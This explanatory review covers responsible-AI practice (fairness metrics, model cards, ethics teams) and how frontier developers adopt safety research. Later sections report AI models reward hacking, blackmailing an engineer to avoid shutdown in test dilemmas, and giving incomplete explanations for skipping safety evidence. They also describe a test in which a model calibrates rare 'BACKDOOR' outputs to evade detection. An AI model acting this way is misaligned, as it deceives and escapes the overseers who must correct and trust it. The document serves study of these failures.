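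Suppose a company uses a model to choose job applicants for interview, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants selected | 50 | 20 |
| Selected applicants who are qualified | 40 | 16 |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 5% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 50% | 20% |

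The model meets a metric called equal opportunity, which requires qualified people to have the same chance of selection in each group. It selects 40 of the 50 qualified people in group A and 16 of the 20 in group B. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, compares overall selection rates and treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. The model's ratio is 20% / 50% = 0.4, well below the threshold. The model also fails equalised odds, a stricter metric than equal opportunity, because unqualified people in group A are four times as likely to be selected as those in group B.

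The conflict is not a fault in the software. For any group,

selection rate = share qualified × (share of qualified applicants selected) / (share of selected applicants who are qualified).

The last two quantities are both 80% in each group, so they cancel, and the ratio of selection rates equals the ratio of the shares of qualified applicants, or 20% / 50% = 0.4. The company can raise this ratio only by making one of those two quantities differ between the groups. To reach 0.8 without changing anything for group A, it would have to select 40 people from group B, at least 20 of whom would be unqualified. If it cut group A's places to 25, at most half of that group's qualified applicants could get an interview.

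To choose between the metrics, a team needs to know what "qualified" means in the data. If the label comes from past managers who underrated people in group B, perhaps 40 of them are actually qualified. The model would then select at most 20 of those 40, and the equal-opportunity result would be false. A toolkit cannot detect this error from the table alone.

Deng and colleagues report that many practitioners studied in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) applied all the metrics in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. An engineer who runs every available metric will usually find some that the model passes, so a toolkit used this way can make matters worse by helping a team present a biased system as fair.

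Some participants in the 2022 toolkit study tried to remove bias by deleting or ignoring the column recording people's sex. A model can often infer sex from other information, such as gaps in employment. Without the column, the team also cannot measure how differently the model treats women and men.

In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists working with explanation tools trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. Researchers reported the same pattern between 2023 and 2025, so wider use of the tools has not eliminated it.

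### From a measurement to a product decision

A team that chooses the right metric still needs someone with authority to act on the result. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them, because measurement does not compete with a product team's other goals. Twelve indicated that they had little insight into how product teams made their final decisions, or that ethics was just one of many considerations.

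Seven of the 26 said that much of the academic literature on subjects such as fairness and explanation did not apply to their work. One recurring reason was that published fairness methods often assume a company knows its users' race or sex, which many companies do not. An ethics team at a social media company instead devised a simple measure of how much individual users' experiences differed. Others divided users by language, region or postcode. These substitutes let a team measure some differences between users, but a postcode is only a rough guide to race, so the results may miss the differences that matter most.

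Teams spread tools more successfully when they added them to software that engineers already used. They would try a metric on one product, check that it was useful, then build it into company-wide systems. At some companies, fairness or toxicity scores now appear automatically when engineers compare two versions of a product. This works like the library default described earlier, but engineers can still launch a version with good sales figures and a poor fairness score.

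Nearly all the studies in Deng and colleagues' review mention a lack of organisational support. Practitioners describe small teams, short deadlines and managers who resist anything that delays a launch. The problem is worse at startups, because many are struggling to survive and have no specialist staff. The review counts studies that mention a problem, not companies that have it, and researchers who ask about barriers will hear about them. But practitioners in many countries and jobs made the same complaint from 2019 to 2025, so the researchers' questions are unlikely to be the only cause.

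There is much less evidence about whether the tools improved any systems. *Why do we do this?* (Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, 2025) notes that little is known about the effects of the many toolkits, checklists and workshops meant to put AI ethics into practice. Measuring those effects would require comparing products built with and without the tools, or the same product before and after, rather than only interviewing people about their workflow.

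### What moved practice besides papers

Many practitioners in the United States and United Kingdom said they first became aware of responsible AI through company policies or public debate, while those in Europe often mentioned the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Privacy came first in all four surveys in the review that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, as one would expect if legislation had directed their attention. Rankings of fairness and transparency varied across the surveys, from high to fairly low.

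Laws can influence companies before they take effect. Practitioners used the EU's AI Act to argue for staff and money while its requirements were still pending. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams persuaded product teams mainly by presenting a problem as a legal risk, a product defect or a potential public crisis. Because regulation is a useful argument, practitioners may overstate its importance when they tell researchers why something changed.

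A legal requirement doesn't ensure that anyone does the work competently. Some studies of finance, healthcare and hiring, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, found that companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it.

In more than 100 of the 161 studies, researchers found that guidelines and tools were too abstract or poorly matched to the work. Engineers, designers and policy analysts whose role is responsible AI can help by turning a general rule into a test that suits a particular product, and studies have included them more often since 2023. Nineteen studies proposed tools for a specific application, industry or stage of development, and researchers designed many of these with practitioners. For example, one team worked with ten AI practitioners on Farsight, which helps people identify possible harms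 while prototyping with a language model.

Madaio and colleagues (2024) describe practitioners learning responsible AI on the job from mentors, peers and informal communities. Ethics staff interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues spent much of their time building relationships with product teams and running workshops. The teams that agreed to cooperate often had a personal interest in fairness and time to spare, so early successes are weak evidence of how a reluctant team would respond.

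At some companies, ethics staff introduced a review before each product release. At first they had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part, but the review became compulsory once senior managers backed it. Unlike a written code, a reviewer can require changes before a launch, which may partly explain why the code of ethics tested by McNamara and colleagues made no detectable difference.

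Ahlawat and colleagues found that companies rarely prioritized problems that were neither a legal risk nor a matter of product quality, and they call the result "minimum viable ethics". This approach makes it easy to leave out harms that fall on people who don't use the product, or that no law yet covers.

### Model cards and datasheets

Documentation is where an idea from a paper has most visibly become routine. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for, how well it works for different groups and where it fails. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which do the same for datasets, including how the data was collected and what it should not be used for. Hugging Face made model cards a standard part of its site for sharing models.

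Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched the cards for keywords to identify which of the usual sections they contained:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
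| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained a model and left out what might go wrong with it. Only about one in 13 models, including those without model cards, had a limitations section. The keyword search could have missed warnings under unusual headings, but probably not enough to change the result. The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling, as newer users uploaded thousands of models.

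Software had written about 85% of the environmental sections in the model cards. Two automated training tools used a fixed template to insert an estimate of carbon emissions. Defaults can therefore fill in a section that authors would otherwise skip, at least when a program can calculate the answer, but it is harder for a program to work out how someone might misuse a model.

A section in a model card does not guarantee useful content. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) compared documentation with the questions in the original model-card proposal. Many answers were vague, and popular models on Hugging Face were no better documented than less popular ones. Liang and colleagues found fuller cards among the top 100, but they checked whether sections existed rather than how well those sections answered particular questions. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party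 Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) sampled 378 cards and found almost no sections on ethical considerations or caveats.

Newer figures look better but come from small samples. Of the 100 model cards examined for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% included evaluation metrics and about 20% covered interpretability. Liang and colleagues found evaluation metrics in 15.4% of the cards they counted, but the two samples and scoring methods differ too much to treat the gap as progress.

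*Learning From the Best* (2026) reports that 12 of 18 model cards for popular models discussed intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Half of the sampled cards had more than 1,000 words, while the median for popular models was under 500. The sample therefore probably overstates how often even popular models' cards contain warnings.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether detailed model cards affect downloads. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models, to account for site-wide changes. Adding a card was associated with a moderate increase in downloads.

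That gives developers a self-interested reason to write cards. It doesn't show that users read the warnings or chose safer models. The short writing time suggests that effort alone doesn't explain why cards are missing. However, the writer was an experienced AI researcher, and testing a model for weaknesses takes far longer than describing them.

There is slightly more evidence that datasheets affect the people who read them. A 2021 study by Karen Boyd, cited by Deng and colleagues, found that datasheets helped machine-learning engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data, though engineers who notice a problem may not fix it. In 2022, Heger and colleagues found that practitioners documented data piecemeal, with little connection to fairness or transparency.

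Documentation seems most likely to change a product when someone inside the company has to approve it. Some people interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues said senior managers read the documents closely before a release, asked how teams had chosen their tests and flagged results that looked cherry-picked. Some companies now include documentation in staff performance targets. At others, the original developers had left and nobody fully understood how a model worked. Frontier developers' system cards are a similar kind of documentation on a much larger scale.

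### How far the findings apply to alignment

Most of the studies in the review concern systems that predict or classify, such as lending and hiring models. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how well the findings apply to generative AI, and call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The organisational findings probably apply best to AI safety. Like staff who work on fairness, those who measure deception or misuse need time before a launch and someone willing to delay it. The misuse of metrics is also likely to recur, since Ren and colleagues found that developers could present general progress as progress on safety. If anything, the problem should be worse for alignment, because a hiring model gives a yes or no that engineers can count, while a chatbot can give a wide range of answers, and practitioners already struggle to define a fair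 one.

Lessons about the role of law are harder to apply to AI safety. Fairness specialists could cite discrimination law and privacy specialists could cite the GDPR, both of which predate current models. Someone who wants to test whether a model conceals its intentions has had fewer established rules to cite. Experience with fairness toolkits is also a better guide to alignment methods that mainly add work, such as extra testing or monitoring, than to RLHF, which made products more useful.

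Product teams also have less control over alignment. An engineer who builds a hiring model can change its training data, but one who builds an application on a commercial language model usually cannot redo its post-training or see how the developer did it. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) call the resulting limit on what each company can see an "accountability horizon". The application engineer can choose a different model, add filters and test the finished product, but the few companies that train the models decide how to align them.

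## How the largest AI developers use published safety research

Many alignment methods work during training, so only Anthropic can use a new one on Claude, though a university team can try it on a small open-weight model. The choices of a few frontier developers therefore affect every application that runs on their models.

Safety research reaches these companies through their own safety teams and through new hires who bring methods with them, as well as through papers. Jan Leike co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences while at DeepMind, and in 2026 co-wrote an account of alignment training at Anthropic. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that experts constantly move between universities and AI companies, although the two groups write surprisingly few papers together.

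Companies also pay for research by people who are not permanent staff, as Anthropic does through its Fellows Program. Outside organizations also test the companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped test Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with its own view that the model posed a low risk in automating AI research.

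Developers also cite safety research on their competitors' methods. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) cites a stress test of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method for training models to reason over written safety rules. A citation alone does not establish adoption, so a developer's written statement that it used a specific method is better evidence.

### Inoculation prompting

Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the developer wanted. For example, a coding model might write a program that returns the right answers to the visible tests but fails on other inputs. If the training data contains such solutions, the model learns to reward hack.

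In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce cheating by asking the model to cheat during training. They added an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". A model that already cheats when told to has less to learn from an example of cheating, so training does less to make it cheat unasked. The model then cheats less in normal use, when the instruction is absent.

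In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters entirely on solutions that cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before the training. The method also reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. But it was sensitive to wording. In the sycophancy experiment, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's answer was right became much less effective when the researchers replaced "behave" with "respond".

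The paper appeared in October 2025. That same month, Tan and colleagues (2025), who had proposed the technique's name, published their own study of it, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In November, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 cited both papers and disclosed that the company had used the method in many of its coding environments since training Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for those two models came out in May, so the company was using the method at least about five months before either paper appeared.

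It is unclear whether the idea came from inside or outside Anthropic. Wichers wrote the paper with ten other people. Of the 11, two listed Anthropic as their employer and two were Anthropic fellows. The rest came from the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, the research centre Constellation, and MATS. But Anthropic was already using the technique, and its documents do not explain who first suggested it.

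Anthropic does not isolate the effect of inoculation prompting on a released model. Its system card reports that Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on a set of coding problems that had led earlier models to cheat, compared with a rate of 14% for Claude Opus 4.1. On tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, the rate was 55% for Opus 4.5 and 80% for Opus 4.1. Both models came after Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting, so the method probably does not explain the difference. Anthropic also says the method is meant to prevent reward hacking from leading to other kinds of misbehaviour, which these tests did not measure.

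Other experiments give reasons for caution. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with an inoculating instruction, and the models behaved well by default. A prompt such as "You are evil" brought the bad behaviour back, and prompts that merely mentioned writing code did so to some degree. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports that simple instructions did not cleanly reduce misalignment when the training data contained more realistic cheating. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it. Wichers and colleagues found that their method sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful prompts.

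### Training on reasons for good behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem in the Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, but in the dilemmas the models used software tools on their own.

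The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well. In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, this helped much less than the team expected. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour in three test dilemmas |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
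| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises, yet this data worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text. Claude wrote the advice data in several steps, and in the last it rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for it. When the team left out that step, the misalignment rate rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

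These results come from experimental models. Among released models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Reporting only the blackmail rate would have made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was.

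Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods, along with more ordinary improvements to data and rewards, substantially improved Claude models from Opus 4.5 onwards. Anthropic made these changes together, so it is unknown how much each one contributed to a released model. The work grew out of Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, so the idea came largely from inside the company. Anthropic again used the methods before publishing them, releasing Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and describing the methods in May 2026.

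### Published tools in pre-release audits

Outside researchers' tests are easier for a company to adopt because it can run them without changing how it trains the model. In December 2024, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research and colleagues published Subversion Strategy, which tests whether a model could misbehave rarely enough to escape detection. Anthropic was using the test by November 2025, when it reported results for Claude Opus 4.5.

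The tester tells the model how many times it will run and that 10% of those runs are tests. The model must output the word "BACKDOOR" at least once in real use and never in a test, without knowing which runs are which. With 1,000 runs, a model that outputs the word with probability *p* each time succeeds with probability

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ × [1 − (1 − *p*)⁹⁰⁰].

A model that acts with probability *p* on each run succeeds if it does not act in any of the 100 tests and acts at least once in the other 900 runs. The chance of success is highest, at roughly 70%, when *p* is about 0.26%. Opus 4.5 reached 63.3% when it could reason in private, close to that maximum. Without private reasoning, it failed at anything beyond a trivially small number of runs. Anthropic calls the test "somewhat of a toy" but found the poor performance without private reasoning reassuring.

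Anthropic also used interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, in the Opus 4.5 audit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", each of which ideally corresponds to a recognisable concept. Researchers inside and outside Anthropic published early versions for language models in 2023. In the audit, Anthropic compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model and examined the features whose activity had changed most.

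In tests of blackmail and sabotage, features associated with storytelling had become more active. Anthropic says the significance is unclear, but one possibility is that the model increasingly treated the scenarios as fiction. If so, its good behaviour in those tests would be less reassuring. The finding is a useful warning about the tests, but the system card does not report any resulting change to the model.

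| Method | Origin | First published | In use at Anthropic by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | Unclear | October 2025 | May 2025 |
| Training on reasons and advice | Mostly inside | May 2026 | November 2025 |
| Subversion Strategy test | Outside | December 2024 | November 2025 |
| Sparse autoencoders | Inside and outside | 2023 | November 2025 |

Anthropic was using both training methods before the papers appeared, so the papers cannot have prompted it to adopt them. It started using the two audit tools after they were published. Four examples from one unusually forthcoming company cannot prove a general rule, but they suggest that outsiders may find it easier to get a test adopted than a training method.

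### What the companies publish

Strauss and colleagues compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six US universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to identify 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies wrote 383 of these and the universities wrote 795.

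Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and found that safety made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' generative-AI papers concerned high-risk uses or problems such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The companies published about 8 papers on misinformation, compared with 53 from the universities. Strauss and colleagues found four papers in the whole collection on moderation and filtering, which companies use widely in their products.

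They attribute this pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to the influence of people concerned about existential risk. Their counts don't test either explanation. Universities did little better, at 6%, despite having no products to protect. Fixing a fault before release may also be cheaper, which would give a company reason to concentrate on that stage.

Strauss and colleagues may also have missed relevant work, because they identified high-risk subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords and left out system cards, where companies report many of their safety tests. But a system card describes one company's model and often gives too little detail for others to reuse its methods. Universities also mostly cannot see the companies' records of how people use their products, so if the companies don't publish research that relies on those records, it may not get published.

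The companies' generative-AI papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. If the companies withhold an important safety result, the rest of the field may therefore lose more than one would expect from the small number of papers they publish.

### Why safety results stay private

*On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay by a participant in MATS, argues that companies have commercial reasons to hold back safety results. A company might attract customers by having the only reliable model, or gain an advantage by meeting a new regulation before its rivals. A safeguard that reduces reward hacking also makes a model more useful, so publishing it helps competitors. A company might also keep quiet about a safeguard it considers too expensive, because publishing it would invite criticism for not using it.

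Current and former OpenAI employees have given conflicting accounts of how much of its safety work the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it was unpublished, while the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao said that most of the company's research relevant to existential risk was published. Both may be right, since French-Owen was describing a much wider range of work, including work on hate speech and prompt injection. Another former employee, Steven Adler, described resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish research that raised a problem without offering a solution.

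Google DeepMind has the most specific reported publication policy. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The embargo covered generative AI in general, not only safety. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become particularly cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival ones. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind's published research fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which fits that account, but the company was also moving staff towards products at the time, which could also have contributed to the fall.

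Two Anthropic researchers told the essay's author that staff were largely free to publish, but that teams weighed a paper's value against the effort of writing it. That effort is one of several innocent explanations for unpublished work. Many improvements are too small or too close to existing methods to make a paper. Details of a successful jailbreak could help attackers, and some safety techniques could help others build more capable models. Some researchers also worry that future models will learn to misbehave from papers describing AI misbehaviour.

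The essay's author thinks that ordinary reasons like these probably explain most unpublished safety work. The months between Anthropic's first use of inoculation prompting and the papers could reflect hoarding or just the time a team needs to test a method and write it up. Evidence of hoarding is more direct in the self-driving car industry. In an interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025), people at car companies described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and crash data as "the new gold".

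### Measuring adoption from outside

Outsiders can count only the methods that companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclosed about their data, models and effects on society. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) still uses the 2025 figure, and no later average appears to have been published by December 2026.

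Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) cautions that the criteria were new, and the index covered Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Those four averaged about 22, judging from the published scores and group averages. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the 18-point drop. This comparison is inexact because some companies had also left the index since 2024.

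Companies that appeared in both years also lost points. OpenAI's score fell by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. The new criteria may account for some of these losses, but Meta also published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model, and Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 late. Companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to find the information.

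When companies disclose less, their use of published safety methods can appear to fall even as it rises. Suppose a group of companies uses 50 such methods and discloses 60% of them, so an observer counts 30. A year later they use 60 methods but disclose only 40%, so the observer counts 24. Someone who surveyed public documents in the summer of 2025 could easily have concluded that no frontier developer used inoculation prompting.

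### Written safety commitments

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks that describe how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks. The frameworks could turn safety research into company policy, for instance by requiring a particular test before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

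Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
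| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A typical company could triple its score by copying commitments competitors have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries without new technical research. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Even the best practices for analysing risk scored only 39%, perhaps because researchers are still working out how to analyse risk from AI. Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI were also weak, and mostly described research the companies hoped to do.

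A low score doesn't establish that a company acts unsafely, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They work at SaferAI, whose founder co-wrote both this assessment and the earlier proposal behind its criteria, so a different organisation might have weighted the criteria differently. California law may also encourage vague commitments. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise only what they are sure they can do.

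Many frameworks leave important decisions to the company's discretion. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires extra safeguards once a model can fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule this out, but Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached them, so the company relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought it could do the job. They may well have been right, but an outsider could not have predicted from the policy how the company would decide.

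### AI systems as readers of safety evidence

AI systems now write much of the leading companies' code and do a growing share of their research, including safety research. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on a model from early 2026, notes that Claude helped build the model and did most of the evaluation. For the Opus 4.5 audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and looked for worrying behaviour in the summaries. When models make some of the decisions engineers used to make, it matters whether they look for evidence about safety.

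In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested in September 2026 whether four models from OpenAI and Anthropic would inspect a safety report before deciding whether to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. The models could also launch the system immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. Tafveez varied the report's cost, the chance that it would reveal a problem and the severity of such problems.

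| Model | Inspected overall | When problems were negligible | When problems were severe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | near 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | near 100% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% |

The severity of a problem affected inspection far more than its probability did. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection by only 13 to 21 percentage points in the three models with room to increase, although nearly all the models' explanations referred to expected value. If *p* is the chance of a problem, *c* is the cost of the report and every problem causes a failure, launching immediately is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* on average. Inspecting first and cancelling if there is a problem is worth 100(1 − *p*) − *c*, so inspecting is better when 150*p* > *c*.

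The main conditions deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points for the report. At a 10% chance of a problem, the report is worth up to 15 points, so a model that followed the formula would inspect at two of the four deductions. At 70%, it is worth up to 105 points, so the model would always inspect. Its inspection rate would rise by 50 percentage points, much more than Tafveez observed. But if only medium and severe problems cause failures, the expected rise across all severities is 25 percentage points, which is closer to the models' behaviour and makes their weak response to probability less clearly a mistake.

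In a separate set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected the evidence when doing so required giving up no points and created no further obligations. When they had to give up 60 points to inspect it, the rate fell to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. Adding a duty to fix problems reduced inspection mainly when it came with a threat of delay or cancellation, and then only for o3 and, slightly, Sonnet 4.6, so the models were not generally avoiding evidence to escape having to fix something.

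Once the models had read about a serious problem, they stopped the launch in 88% to 100% of the cases that called for it. Their explanations for skipping evidence were less reliable. Tafveez reran cases in which a model had skipped the evidence, this time telling it that a named report might exist instead of offering only general background records. This changed 48% to 80% of the decisions, but only 20% to 68% of the new explanations mentioned the change. A company that asks an agent why it ignored a safety report may therefore get an incomplete answer.

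All four models had newer successors by the end of 2026. The experiment was also simpler than real work because Tafveez told the models that safety evidence might be available and what it would cost. An agent writing training code would have to realise on its own that it needed such evidence, then work out which of thousands of papers applied. Companies could make this easier by putting relevant test results and known failures in the files an agent works from. Inspecting the evidence would then cost the agent almost nothing, much as in the scenarios where all four models inspected it every time.
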